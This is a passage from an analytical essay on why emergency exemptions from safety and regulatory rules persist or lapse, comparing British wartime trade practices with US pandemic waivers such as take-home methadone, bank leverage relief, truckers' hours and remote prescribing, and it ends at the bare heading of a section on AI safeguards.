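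The Act also hurt people who had not been party to the bargain. The minister explained in Hansard (1920) that where employing women had changed a trade practice, employers had to replace them with men. Another member told the Commons in 1919 that 792,000 women worked in the affected trades in July 1918 and only 450,000 of them were directly replacing men.

The Act is better evidence about the remedy than about the problem, because the main conflict was between employers and unions. It is not clear that employers wanted the old practices back and were each waiting for the others to restore them first.

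### The duty that never took effect

Parliament repeated the promise during the Second World War. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, told the Commons in 1942 that nobody should gain a "competitive" or other advantage over those who had honoured the bargain. The Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Act 1942 required employers to restore the old practices within two months of the end of the war and keep them for 18 months. But the Act let the government decide which date counted as the end of the war.

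By November 1950 the government had still not set an official end date for the war, which would have brought back the old working practices. Hansard (1950) records that it had postponed the date every year, with the agreement of employers and unions, because they thought restoring those practices would harm the economy. Women were still doing jobs once reserved for men. George Isaacs, then Minister of Labour, believed that neither employers nor unions wanted to go back, and he proposed a bill that would let the government leave the date open indefinitely.

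Fear of going first cannot explain why these wartime practices lasted, because the law could have restored the old practices everywhere at once. The people the law was meant to protect agreed not to use it.

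## The case that lasting exemptions are the ones worth keeping

Britain's wartime working practices lasted partly because ministers, employers and unions thought that going back to the old ones would harm the economy. Other exemptions may last for the same reason. Governments seldom learn what a safety rule is worth, because people seldom stop following one on purpose. An emergency forces them to stop, which lets governments see what happens without the rule. If nothing important gets worse, keeping the exemption is a sensible response to new information, and it is a mistake to blame lobbying or forgetfulness.

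### What a suspended rule can reveal

McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer (2022), in *A Fresh Start*, make this argument about pandemic exemptions. They work at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation. In their view, rules pile up because agencies rarely check whether old ones work. The federal code of regulations grew from 9,745 pages in 1950 to 185,984 in 2019. Officials who have spent years mastering a rule have a stake in keeping it, and so do companies that the rule protects from competition.

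In the invented example of the 20 plants, the small group with large stakes wanted the relaxed rule, but McLaughlin and colleagues describe small groups that want the strict one, so Olson's logic works against the exemption. When the pandemic began, 28 states required hospitals to get permission before adding beds, which shielded existing hospitals from new rivals. Only 23 states let nurse practitioners assess and treat patients without a doctor's approval, and doctors reliably oppose giving them more independence. If rules like these return after an emergency, the public may not benefit.

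McLaughlin and colleagues treat suspending a rule as close to admitting that it does not serve the public. Idaho adopted a similar principle in June 2020, when Governor Brad Little issued an order covering more than 150 rules that state agencies had waived. If an agency had needed to waive a rule to protect people during the emergency, the order presumed that the rule was unnecessary or counterproductive at other times, unless someone showed otherwise.

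That presumption is wrong whenever the emergency made the rule more burdensome to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire inspection has a benefit of 10 to a nursing home's residents and normally imposes a burden of 4. In a pandemic the inspector may bring in the virus, which raises the burden to 15. Officials are right to suspend inspections and to resume them afterwards. The suspension shows that an inspection isn't worth a burden of 15, but not whether it is worth a burden of 4. McLaughlin and colleagues concede that suspending a rule does not prove it was bad, and they would have a commission review each suspended rule.

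### A commission for suspended rules

Their model is the commission that closed surplus US military bases. Members of Congress used to protect bases in their own districts even when military experts considered them obsolete. From 1988 an independent commission drew up lists of bases to close, and each list took effect unless Congress rejected it. The process closed 350 bases in five rounds.

Under the proposed "Fresh Start Initiative", a relaxed rule would stay relaxed until someone had plausibly shown that restoring it would serve a legitimate public purpose. A commission of 12 to 24 academic experts would spend three to six months listing every rule the government had relaxed during the pandemic, then weigh earlier research and the experience of doing without those rules. It would decide which rules to drop permanently and which to restore, with major changes or an eventual expiry date.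 Nobody could amend the package, and it would take effect unless both houses of Congress and the president rejected it.

This would force a decision on exemptions that might otherwise last because nobody was paying attention. A company would also find it harder to save one favourable rule, since it would have to defeat the entire package.

But the starting presumption would matter most where evidence was scarcest. A few years without a disaster are little evidence of whether a rule against rare disasters is needed, so such a rule might stay suspended for lack of proof, although "plausibly" is a low enough standard that a report on an old accident might meet it. The plan also has no option to restore a rule permanently and unchanged. Officials and companies with a direct interest in keeping the old rules cannot serve on the commission, but the plan does not mention those with an interest in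 keeping the exemptions.

Six months would be very little time for a commission's review. *Regulatory Relief To Support Economic Recovery*, published by the Department of Health and Human Services in November 2020, listed 382 pandemic actions by that department alone. To review those in six months, a commission would have had to judge about three every working day, and it would still have had the rest of the government to cover.

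The department had published the list to ask the public which changes had helped or harmed patients, which it should keep, and what evidence people had. It gave people about a month to respond. Three months after publication, President Biden revoked the executive order that had prompted the request.

### How many pandemic exemptions lasted

Well-known exemptions make persistence seem more common than it is. Trucks weighing 80,000 pounds are still on the road, and economists can still study old coal plants. Few people will remember that FDA relaxed its enforcement of the egg safety rule during the pandemic, because that policy ended with the health emergency. A fair count has to start from a list of everything that agencies relaxed, whether or not the change lasted.

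For US health care, the totals vary with what people count. The law firm King & Spalding put the number of waived or modified requirements at nearly 200, while GAO reported in *COVID-19 Program Flexibilities and Considerations for Their Continuation* (2021) that CMS had issued more than 200 waivers for Medicare. King & Spalding expected "many" to end with the emergency, and Paddock, Dilcher and Ranganathan expected the "vast majority" to do so in *Tracking the Waivers* (2023). The American Hospital Association (2022) reported that CMS's policy was to end its waivers with the emergency unless it had specified otherwise. None of these statements gives the number that actually ended, and CMS spread the details over separate fact sheets for each type of provider.

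Three narrower counts start from a known total. The earliest is from a study of Medicare rule changes by two consultants at Health Management Associates for the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. They found 244 changes by January 8, 2021, according to HealthPayerIntelligence's *How to Assess the Future of Emergency, COVID-19 Medicare Policies*. The government had already expanded 27 of them or made them permanent, according to Medicare Rights Center's *The Commonwealth Fund Considers Which Pandemic-Related Medicare Changes Should Continue* (2021), and had ended two.

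GAO's *CMS Needs to Address Risks Posed by Provider Enrollment Waivers and Flexibilities* (2022) has the best official count. It lists 47 measures that CMS took to keep enough health workers available, and their end dates. FDA published the third count in the Federal Register (2023), where it announced what would happen to the 72 pandemic guidance documents still in effect.

| What was counted | Total | Ended or due to end | Kept | Still temporary, with no decision |
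|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare rule changes, January 2021 | 244 | 2 | 27 | 215 |
| Medicare workforce measures, December 2022 | 47 | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| FDA guidance documents, March 2023 | 72 | 44 | 28 | 0 |

On the two later counts, 85% of the workforce measures and 61% of the FDA documents had ended or were due to end. CMS planned to keep parts of two of the 40 workforce measures counted as ended. GAO also left out remote consultations, which include some of the best-known exemptions that survived, so its list probably understates how often exemptions lasted. FDA's figures probably overstate it, because the agency had already withdrawn some of the more than 80 documents it had issued, and many of the 28 it kept were advice on developing COVID-19 vaccines and drugs, not relaxed safety rules.

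Most of these exemptions lapsed, as the opposing view predicts, but that doesn't show that the best ones survived. GAO's list suggests that an exemption's legal basis may have affected whether it lasted. Thirty-six of the 47 measures relied only on section 1135, the emergency waiver power, and just one of those had no end date. CMS had made the other 11 at least partly by changing its regulations. Six of these had no end date, and CMS kept parts of two more.

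The legal form of a measure therefore predicted very well whether it would last. A section 1135 waiver has to end with the emergency however well it has worked, so its lapse is almost no evidence about its merits. CMS may have changed its regulations mainly where it already thought the new rule was better. If so, merit did matter, but CMS judged it before it had much experience to learn from. For example, on May 8, 2020, eight weeks into the national emergency, CMS published a rule with no end date that let nurse practitioners and some other clinicians certify that a patient needed care at home. Any good evidence for that rule must have come mostly from before the pandemic.

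### Take-home methadone

The best case for learning is methadone, an opioid that relieves withdrawal and craving in people addicted to other opioids. In the United States, only specially certified clinics may dispense it for this purpose. Under rules dating from 2001, new patients had to take their doses at the clinic while staff watched, except for one take-home dose a week and doses for days when the clinic was closed. They could not get a month's supply until they had been in treatment for two years.

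In March 2020 the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal agency that oversees the clinics, let states relax these limits so that clinics could give stable patients up to 28 days of take-home doses and less stable patients up to 14. SAMHSA later extended the exemption beyond the end of the health emergency, and in February 2024 it issued a permanent rule. A clinic may now give a patient up to 7 days of take-home doses during the first two weeks of treatment, 14 days from the third week and 28 days after a month, if a clinician judges it safe.

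Critics had reason to worry about overdoses. A regular patient's ordinary dose can kill someone who is not used to opioids, such as a child who finds the bottle. Methadone also builds up in the body over several days, so a patient who takes extra doses can be in danger long after the effects seem to have worn off. Some patients might sell their doses. But a daily trip to a clinic can make a patient lose a job, and patients who drop out of treatment often return to more dangerous drugs.

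In a 2022 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Christopher Jones and colleagues looked for an increase in overdose deaths across the United States. They used an interrupted time series, which checks whether a trend changes when a policy begins. Overdose deaths involving methadone and those not involving it both jumped in March 2020. Deaths without methadone then kept rising, while deaths involving methadone held steady. Methadone's share of overdose deaths fell from 4.5% in 2019 to 3.2% in 2021.

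The falling share proves little by itself, because illegal fentanyl was driving up the total. The steady number is more reassuring, but the exemption began in the same month as the lockdowns, so the study cannot rule out that take-home doses contributed to the initial jump. Death records also do not show whether the methadone came from a clinic or from a prescription for pain.

Ontario also relaxed its limits at the same time. In a 2022 study in *JAMA*, Tara Gomes and colleagues compared patients there who were given more take-home doses with patients who were not, weighting the two groups to make them as similar as possible. Among methadone patients who had been attending daily, those who began taking doses home overdosed at a rate of 6.9% a year, compared with 9.5% for the others, and were less likely to stop treatment. However, doctors presumably gave extra doses to the patients they trusted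 most, and weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

The two studies are stronger evidence together because they have different weaknesses. Doctors' choices about which patients to trust cannot distort a count of all deaths in the country, and the lockdowns cannot explain a difference between two groups of patients in the same months. A large rise in deaths would probably have shown up in at least one of the studies. The evidence is weaker for new patients, because the pandemic exemption was most generous to stable ones. The permanent rule, by contrast, allows a month's supply after only a month of treatment.

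### Whether agencies learned from the other exemptions

Few agencies gathered evidence of this quality. In GAO's 2021 survey, 15 of the 24 agencies had finished assessing at least one of their flexibilities, and 10 had used an assessment to make a decision, such as whether to change or end a flexibility.

Even these figures overstate how thoroughly agencies assessed their exemptions. GAO counted any gathering of evidence about what had gone well or badly as an assessment, and an agency needed only one to qualify, however many exemptions it had not examined. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, found that its community meetings drew more people and cost less when held online, which is useful but isn't evidence about safety. The Department of Energy, which had suspended penalties for missing some safety and security tests and training, was one of four agencies that told GAO they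 had not yet assessed at least one of the flexibilities they discussed.

The survey took place during the pandemic, when five more agencies were midway through their first assessments. GAO itself warned that assessing a measure too early could give incomplete results. The survey therefore cannot show how much agencies eventually learned.

An agency can collect figures and still not learn whether a safeguard mattered, as CMS did with new Medicare suppliers. Until October 2021 it waived fingerprint checks for the types of supplier it considered most likely to commit fraud, and about 7,300 enrolled without them. GAO found that companies supplying medical equipment made up 4% of all enrolments under the pandemic waivers but 83% of the 208 that CMS later revoked. CMS revoked about one in 50 of the equipment suppliers' enrolments, compared with one in 6,000 of all others.

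The gap may not be evidence against the waivers, because CMS had rated equipment suppliers as riskier before the pandemic. The right comparison is with equipment suppliers who enrolled after full checks. By August 2022 CMS had not planned an evaluation, although its own pandemic plan called for one. Officials nevertheless told GAO that doing the missed fingerprint checks would bring no benefit, because they already searched criminal records by name. CMS had earlier justified fingerprinting partly by saying that people lie about their names.

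In another case, CMS let senior doctors in rural areas go on supervising trainees by video indefinitely because it thought access to care and training there outweighed its concerns about supervision. It acknowledged that it would need more data to decide whether to expand the exemption or end it.

CMS ended some of its nursing home waivers early, partly because of the harm its inspectors found. Vaccination rates had also risen, and homes had become better at handling outbreaks, according to the American Hospital Association.

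An agency can tell whether an exemption is safe or only seems safe if it can compare outcomes with and without the rule, and if the harm is common enough to measure. The methadone exemption met both conditions. The poultry worker study had a comparison group but no measurements from before the speed-up. The fire drill waiver had no comparison, and there were too few fires to measure its effect.

Agencies could compare outcomes with and without a rule by restoring it in stages. Suppose CMS had brought back full training for nurse aides in half the states, chosen at random, six months before the rest. If 5% of residents with trained aides developed pressure ulcers and 6% of those without did, two groups of 10,000 residents would have about 500 and 600 cases. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 60 cases if one resident's risk did not depend on another's.

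Six months is too short for any staged return to measure deaths from nursing home fires. CMS could instead have held unannounced drills at a random sample of homes and measured how long staff took to get everyone out, which is what the drills were meant to improve.

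## Why some pandemic exemptions lasted and others lapsed

Few agencies had evidence on their exemptions as good as that on take-home methadone, so something other than evidence must often have decided which ones lasted. Comparing exemptions from the same crisis can help identify it, because the rival explanations predict different outcomes once the emergency fades.

### Where the explanations disagree

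If an exemption has an expiry date, forgetting can't explain why it lasted beyond that date, because a forgotten exemption would have ended then. A renewal means that somebody remembered the exemption and wanted it to continue. A lapse is harder to interpret, because the exemption may have had no defenders or its defenders may have lost.

Supporters may want to keep an exemption because they profit from it or because they think the old rule was bad. As at the Energy Department, these motives are easiest to tell apart when they would lead to different behaviour. Once their stated reason no longer applies, supporters motivated by profit may look for a new one, while those who act from belief should stop asking for the exemption. Those who act from belief should also accept a safeguard that deals with the risk, even if it leaves them worse off.

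If officials kept or ended exemptions on their merits, we would expect exemptions with good results to last longer than those with bad ones, and officials to have seen the results before deciding. But there can also be good reason to end an exemption with a spotless record, because it may have been worth its risks only during a shortage.

Four US exemptions are useful to compare because they all began in March or April 2020 and the agencies responsible could extend them without a new law.

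### Treasuries and reserves in the leverage ratio

A leverage ratio requires a bank to fund a minimum share of its assets with capital, such as shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. The share is the same however safe the assets are. Under the supplementary leverage ratio, the largest US banking groups had to keep capital worth 5% of their total exposure. For a group constrained by this limit, adding $100 billion of US Treasury bonds required another $5 billion of capital, although other capital rules treated the bonds as riskless.

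On April 1, 2020, the Federal Reserve let these groups exclude Treasuries and reserves (banks' deposits at the Fed) from the calculation until March 31, 2021. In May, regulators offered the groups' subsidiary banks the same option. Investors were rushing into safe assets and customers were depositing more money, which pushed banks closer to the limit. The resulting cut in capital requirements was $55 billion, assuming every eligible bank took part, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2021).

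In February 2021, SIFMA (2021), a securities industry trade group, and two banking groups publicly asked the Federal Reserve to extend the exclusion. Another bank lobby wanted it extended indefinitely, according to *U.S. Fed's Powell faces political test on bank capital relief*, a Reuters analysis in Lincoln Daily News. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown opposed an extension and argued that banks short of capital should stop paying it out to shareholders. The senators also had letters from two regulators confirming that the exclusion would end in March.

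The Federal Reserve (2021) let the exclusion expire on schedule because the Treasury market had stabilised. Brown called this a victory, according to Law360's *Regulators Will Let COVID-19 Capital Relief For Banks Expire*. The exclusion lapsed although powerful firms wanted to keep it and nothing had visibly gone wrong. The banks had invested little that they could not recover, since they can sell Treasuries easily. SIFMA admitted that none of its members would fall short of the requirement when the exclusion ended, though it expected the requirement to constrain them more as government borrowing grew.

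In November 2025 regulators permanently loosened the leverage ratio in a different way. Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, a Federal Reserve staff memo, that Treasuries and reserves still count, but the buffer above the 3% minimum, previously 2%, is now half of an existing surcharge based on how much a group's failure would endanger the financial system. For subsidiary banks the total requirement fell from 6% to at most 4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). The staff estimated that the change cut capital requirements by $13 billion for the groups as a whole and by $219 billion for their subsidiary banks, though almost all of the $219 billion would have to stay within the groups.

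Regulators had proposed a version of this formula in 2018, before the trade groups asked for it in their 2021 letter. As with the poultry lines, the industry eventually got something it had wanted before the pandemic. The pandemic isn't needed to explain the change, even though it may look like the pandemic exclusion returning in another form.

The merits of the leverage ratio change remain in dispute. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025), dissenting in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, argued that it made bank failures more likely and that banks would use the freed capital for payouts or more profitable business. Another governor, Miran (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, wanted to go further and permanently exclude Treasuries and reserves from the ratio. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market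 function*, reported the Federal Reserve's head of supervision as saying that by October 2026 banks were using the extra room to hold more Treasuries. That counts against part of Barr's argument, but his main doubt was whether the change would help in a crisis, which has not yet been tested.

### Truck drivers' hours

Federal rules normally limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift. On March 13, 2020, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) lifted these limits, along with some other rules, for drivers carrying emergency supplies. It extended the exemption many times, and by late 2021 each extension lasted three months, according to an FMCSA list.

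Over time, carriers used the exemption less for pandemic relief. FMCSA's *Assessment of the Continued Need for COVID-19 Emergency Declaration* (2022) reports that they mostly used it to move groceries, livestock and animal feed. Between October 2021 and July 2022, its use for COVID-19 tests, treatments and protective supplies fell by almost half. In September 2022 the agency asked the public whether carriers' use of the exemption still fitted its purpose and whether that use had affected safety.

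Those who could benefit from the exemption disagreed about whether to keep it. The American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, said most of its members no longer needed the exemption and wanted it to expire. According to Overdrive's *Owner-ops, groups*, some feared it would help others get around the normal limits. Livestock haulers had used the exemption heavily, and a group representing drivers who own their trucks wanted the limits loosened permanently. FMCSA let the exemption expire on October 15, 2022.

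No company had to buy anything to let its drivers work longer, so none had an investment to protect by keeping the exemption. *FMCSA Extends COVID-19 Emergency Declaration for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2020) reported early in the pandemic that many eligible fleets were choosing not to use the exemption. The large companies' position also suggests that competition can work against an exemption. A company that keeps to the normal limits may lose business to one that doesn't, and would then prefer that the rule apply to everyone again.

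The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued from the exemption's safety record that drivers could judge for themselves when to rest. *FMCSA's COVID-19 emergency declaration expires without extension*, an article in the association's own magazine, Land Line, reports that FMCSA knew of only two crashes involving drivers who were using the exemption, neither of which caused more than minor injuries. The crash count is weak evidence, because FMCSA did not ask carriers to report their trips until the autumn of 2021, so nobody can calculate a crash rate per mile. The agency might also not have heard of every crash.

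In *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2022), published six weeks after the pandemic exemption expired, FMCSA refused a separate exemption for livestock haulers that six farm groups had sought in a case dating from 2018. Most of the more than 360 comments supported the request, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, was among 43 opponents. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA rejects work-rule exemption for livestock haulers*, the exemption would essentially have allowed 21 or more hours of driving in one shift when combined with those the haulers already had.

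In October 2023 FMCSA also narrowed the automatic relief truckers get in future emergencies. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA limits scope of emergency regulatory waivers* connects this to concern about how broad and long the pandemic exemptions had been. The owner-drivers objected that the agency had no evidence of harm. Several organisations petitioned FMCSA to reconsider, and in January 2026 it proposed lengthening the automatic relief in regional emergencies from 14 days back to 30, according to the Federal Register. Truckers may regain some flexibility in future emergencies, but the proposal would not restore their pandemic exemption.

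### Hand sanitizer from new manufacturers

US law treats hand sanitizer as a drug. In March 2020, FDA let companies that were not drug manufacturers, such as distilleries, make it from alcohol if they followed instructions on ingredients and labels. The policy was meant for the public health emergency, which lasted until May 2023, but FDA ended it more than 16 months earlier. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2021) told these companies to stop production under the policy by December 31, 2021. Moore (2021), in *FDA Withdraws Temporary Hand Sanitizer Policies Effective December 31, 2021*, explained that they could sell what they had already made until March 31, 2022, but had to follow the ordinary rules if they wanted to keep making sanitizer.

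FDA's *Q&A for Industry* attributes the decision to people being able to find sanitizer again. An FDA official told PPAI, a trade association for makers of promotional products, that established suppliers were producing more and that the notice period gave newer ones time to change their plans. Some of the newcomers had presumably spent money on equipment and ingredients. But a distillery could go back to making spirits, and its sanitizer was worth much less once the shortage ended, so it had little reason to fight for the exemption.

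Some hand sanitizer caused visible harm during the pandemic. FDA's *Hand Sanitizers* warned of a sharp increase in products labeled as containing ordinary alcohol that also contained methanol, a poisonous alcohol. Four Americans died after drinking such products and three suffered damage to their sight, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin. But neither account shows that companies working under the temporary policy made the contaminated products. The end of the shortage better explains why FDA ended the policy, since the agency did not give contamination as its reason.

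### Controlled drugs prescribed by video

In the early 2000s, 18-year-old Ryan Haight fatally overdosed on Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. A 2008 law named after him generally requires clinicians to see a patient in person at least once before prescribing controlled drugs online. The law allows several exceptions, including one for clinicians with a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A 2018 law gave the DEA one year to create that registration, but it had still not done so in 2020.

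In March 2020 the DEA let clinicians prescribe controlled drugs without first seeing the patient in person. Patients who lived far from a doctor or had trouble travelling gained access to treatment, and companies built businesses on online prescriptions. Some companies abused the exemption. In 2025 a federal jury convicted the founder of Done, an online company that treated attention deficit disorder, of conspiring to distribute stimulants illegally. The case shows that the exemption carried a risk, but it doesn't show how often remote clinicians prescribed badly or whether in-person clinicians did better.

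DEA tried to bring back in-person examinations for many patients in February 2023. It received a record 38,000 comments, some from members of Congress, according to McDermott's *DEA extends telemedicine flexibilities controlled substance prescribing for 2026*. DEA instead extended the exemption, eventually to the end of 2024 and later to the end of 2025. On the last day of 2025, it issued a fourth extension, to the end of 2026 (DEA (2025)). The agency said it wanted "to prevent disruption of care", according to the law firm Robinson+Cole's *DEA Extends Tele-Prescribing Flexibilities Yet Again*.

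On December 2, 2026, DEA (2026) announced a permanent rule, effective January 1, 2027, that finally creates the special registration, which will let clinicians prescribe without an in-person visit. Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists, may use it for the most tightly controlled prescription drugs, which include Adderall and many opioids. Clinicians must check databases of earlier prescriptions in the patient's state, their own state and some others. According to DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a temporary authority to prescribe remotely also continues until August 15, 2027.

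The exemption therefore became permanent in a stricter form. A telehealth industry advocacy group welcomed the rule (Cardillo, 2026, *ATA Action Applauds Landmark DEA Final Rule Establishing Permanent Special Registration*), but Vaidya (2026), in *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances*, reported that industry lobbyists feared some provisions would reduce access. DEA had already dropped a separate registration for online platforms. It had also dropped a requirement to check prescriptions nationwide, because comments had persuaded it that such checks were impracticable.

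Forgetting cannot explain four extensions, and DEA's wish for discretion is also a poor explanation, since the agency had tried to restore much of the old rule. It is much harder to tell whether supporters were acting on their interests or their beliefs, because companies and patients asked for the same thing, and a patient who fears losing treatment has an interest at least as strong as a company's.

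DEA's reason for the extensions suggests a version of Coate and Morris's argument that does not depend on lobbying. Each year, more patients relied on a remote clinician, so ending the exemption would have forced more of them to find another clinician or go without one. Even an official who cared only about patients might have refused the exemption in 2019 but been unwilling to end it in 2025.

It is less clear whether the exemptions that lasted were the ones that deserved to. DEA added safeguards, which suggests that it weighed the risks. But the new rule does not require clinicians to file reports until 2032, so DEA made the exemption permanent years before it will have the information in them.

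### What expiry dates do to tax breaks

The leverage exclusion ended on its expiry date, but the remote prescribing exemption was renewed four times when it was due to expire. Legal scholars have studied the same difference in tax law, where Congress often grants breaks for only a year or two. In *Shakedown at Gucci Gulch* (2006), Edward McCaffery and Linda Cohen argued that politicians benefit from keeping a tax question unsettled, because the people affected keep contributing money. Legislators can seek contributions for a permanent tax break only once, but they can seek them again each time a two-year break comes up for renewal.

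Rebecca Kysar made a similar argument in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), and added that expiry dates help Congress hide what tax breaks cost. A credit that costs $10 billion a year appears in a ten-year budget estimate as $100 billion if it is permanent, but as $20 billion if it ends after two years, even though Congress can renew it four times to cover the full ten years.

George Yin defended temporary measures in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (2009). He pointed out that Congress counts the cost of a permanent tax break only once, when it passes the law, and the estimate ignores everything after the tenth year. Congress has to count the cost of a temporary tax break again at every renewal. Lobbyists should also be willing to pay less for a two-year tax break than for a permanent one, so repeated campaigns need not cost them more in total.

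Congress made one well-known temporary tax break permanent and let another expire. In 1981 it created a tax credit for companies' research spending, set to expire at the end of 1985. It renewed the credit more than a dozen times, sometimes after letting it lapse, and made it permanent in December 2015. In late 2010, with unemployment still high after the financial crisis, Congress cut the Social Security tax on wages by two percentage points for one year. The cut benefited about 160 million workers and was worth $1,000 to someone earning $50,000. Congress extended it through 2012 and then let it end.

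Olson's theory predicts this difference, because companies that do a lot of research are easier to organise than 160 million workers. But many economists also thought research deserved permanent support, while the wage tax cut was a response to a weak economy. The two cases therefore don't show whether lobbying or merit made the difference, and neither does remote prescribing.

Studies of frequently renewed tax breaks also overlook those that ended at their first expiry date, so they cannot show how often expiry dates work. A lapse does more damage to a safety exemption than to a tax break, because Congress can restore a tax credit retroactively and send companies the money they missed. When it retroactively restored Medicare's coverage of remote consultations in early 2026, it could pay for those held during the lapse, but it could not give patients the appointments they had missed.

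### Comparing the cases

The table below compares these four exemptions with nine cases from earlier sections. A plus means the factor was present and favoured keeping the exemption, whether or not it decided the outcome. A minus means it was absent or worked against the exemption, ± means it worked both ways, and a question mark means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Case | Lobbying | Investment | Agency discretion | Clean record | Forgetting | Lost inspectors | Competition | Outcome |
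|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage exclusion | + | − | − | + | − | ? | ? | Lapsed |
| Truck drivers' hours | ± | − | − | + | − | ? | − | Lapsed |
| Hand sanitizer | ? | ? | − | − | − | ? | ? | Ended early |
| Remote prescribing | + | + | − | ? | − | ? | ? | Permanent, with safeguards |
| Nursing home waivers | ? | − | − | ± | ? | + | − | Lapsed in law |
| Drug factory inspections | ? | − | ? | ? | ? | + | ? | Resumed at a lower level |
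| Take-home methadone | ? | ? | ? | + | − | ? | ? | Permanent |
| Poultry line speeds | + | + | ? | + | − | ? | + | Extended, permanent rule proposed |
| Old coal plants | ? | + | − | − | ? | ? | ? | Lasted for decades |
| 80,000-pound trucks | + | + | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Permanent |
| Energy Department sites | ? | ? | + | ? | − | ? | − | Still in force |
| Shuttle seals | ? | ? | ? | + | + | ? | ? | Lasted until the accident |
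| British practices, 1942 | + | ? | ? | ? | − | ? | − | Old rules never returned |

The amount firms invested is the factor that best matches whether an exemption lasted. All four exemptions that firms had clearly built around have lasted, and all four that required little or no investment ended, at least in law. But the investment may partly be a result of the exemptions lasting, because firms have more time to invest when an exemption stays in place for decades. If the leverage exclusion had lasted ten years, banks might have built businesses that depended on it too.

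Lobbying occurred in four cases where the exemption lasted and in one where it lapsed. Some exemptions with clean records also lasted while others lapsed. The truckers and the banks lost their exemptions despite theirs, so a clean record may matter mainly when whoever decides already wants to continue the exemption.

Agencies' wish for discretion poorly explains the pandemic cases, because in most of them the agency let the exemption lapse or tried to tighten it. The exception is the Department of Energy, which was exempting itself.

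Forgetting has only one plus, but this comparison was bound to underrate it because people write about exemptions that somebody fought over or that ended in disaster. A forgotten open-ended waiver would leave few traces, and the close referendums suggest that such measures can last a very long time. Loss of inspectors likewise shows up only in the two cases where somebody counted inspections. It affected whether anyone checked compliance with the old rules, but not whether those rules returned.

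### Harm, beneficiaries or the default

Three simple rules could have predicted the outcomes of the four main cases. An exemption might end if visible harm appears and otherwise last. It might last if organised beneficiaries mostly want it and otherwise end. Or it might follow the default, which is whatever happens if officials do nothing.

| Exemption | Prediction from visible harm | Prediction from beneficiaries | Prediction from the default | What happened |
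|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage exclusion | Lasts | Lasts | Ends | Ended |
| Truck drivers' hours | Lasts | Ends | Ends | Ended |
| Hand sanitizer | Ends | Ends | Lasts until the emergency ends | Ended early |
| Remote prescribing | Ends | Lasts | Ends | Lasted |

Who benefited from an exemption predicts three of the four outcomes, the default predicts two, and visible harm predicts one. These scores involve some judgement. For truck drivers, the default prediction was wrong several times before it was right, because FMCSA kept renewing the exemption during the emergency. The scoring also counts the end of the sanitizer policy as a correct prediction for visible harm, although FDA gave a different reason for ending it.

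The beneficiaries' lead means very little with only four cases. Random guessing would get at least three of them right 31% of the time. With three independent sets of random guesses, there would be a 68% chance that at least one set got three or more right.

The default predicts outcomes much better in GAO's list of Medicare workforce measures, a larger and less selective group than the four main cases. Legal form predicted most of the outcomes there. Probably no one fought hard to keep most of these measures. Organised groups argued at length over three of the four main cases, and the default is likely to matter least in such disputes.

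The evidence therefore suggests that both expiry dates and beneficiaries matter. Most exemptions with an expiry date lapse because nobody tries hard enough to extend them. When somebody does try, the strength and unity of the beneficiaries help predict whether the exemption lasts. Strong beneficiaries can still lose, as banks did over the leverage exclusion, where they faced organised opponents and a regulator that had promised an end date in writing. In DEA's case, thousands of patients would have lost their treatment if the exemption had lapsed.

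Visible harm is a poor predictor of which exemptions lapsed, partly because agencies seldom measured it. An agency can hardly respond to harm if it does not look for it or cannot tell whether the exemption caused it. Nursing homes were an exception, as CMS restored some rules early partly because of visible harm there.

### What it would take to settle the question

The leverage exclusion shows that powerful beneficiaries do not always win, and remote prescribing shows that an expiry date does not always end an exemption. But a few hand-picked cases cannot show how often powerful beneficiaries lose or exemptions outlast their expiry dates. Choosing the cases after their outcomes are known adds a risk of bias, because it is tempting to pick those that fit the argument and to notice investment or lobbying only where an exemption lasted.

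A better study would begin with a complete list of the exemptions governments granted in a crisis, drawn up before anyone knew which would last. The Department of Health and Human Services' list of 382 pandemic actions would be a good start. For each exemption, researchers would record its legal form, its expiry date, who could renew it, and whether anyone had proposed or refused the same change before the crisis. They would also record how much the beneficiaries spent on lobbying before and during the crisis, and how much they invested before the first expiry date.

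The researchers would then follow every exemption for perhaps ten years, recording each renewal, lapse and conversion, along with news coverage, inspections and measured harm. They would need to visit some workplaces to check whether people followed the restored rules. They could judge each exemption's merit by asking experts to rate the evidence for it without telling them whether it had lasted.

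Researchers would need a large sample to test why some exemptions lasted. Suppose officials renew 50% of exemptions with organised beneficiaries and 30% of those without. Researchers would need about 93 exemptions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need many more to separate seven explanations, because exemptions that attract lobbying also tend to attract investment.

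Officials may give short expiry dates to exemptions they already distrust, which would make expiry dates look more effective than they are. Even a large dataset would not fully solve this problem, but the US states offer a way around it. Many relaxed similar licensing and facility rules in 2020, and some of their exemptions ended on dates set by the legislative calendar or by a governor's general emergency order. If two states granted the same exemption for the same reasons, but only one had to vote to keep it, comparing them several years later would show how much the expiry date mattered.

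## AI safeguards relaxed on grounds of urgency or competition

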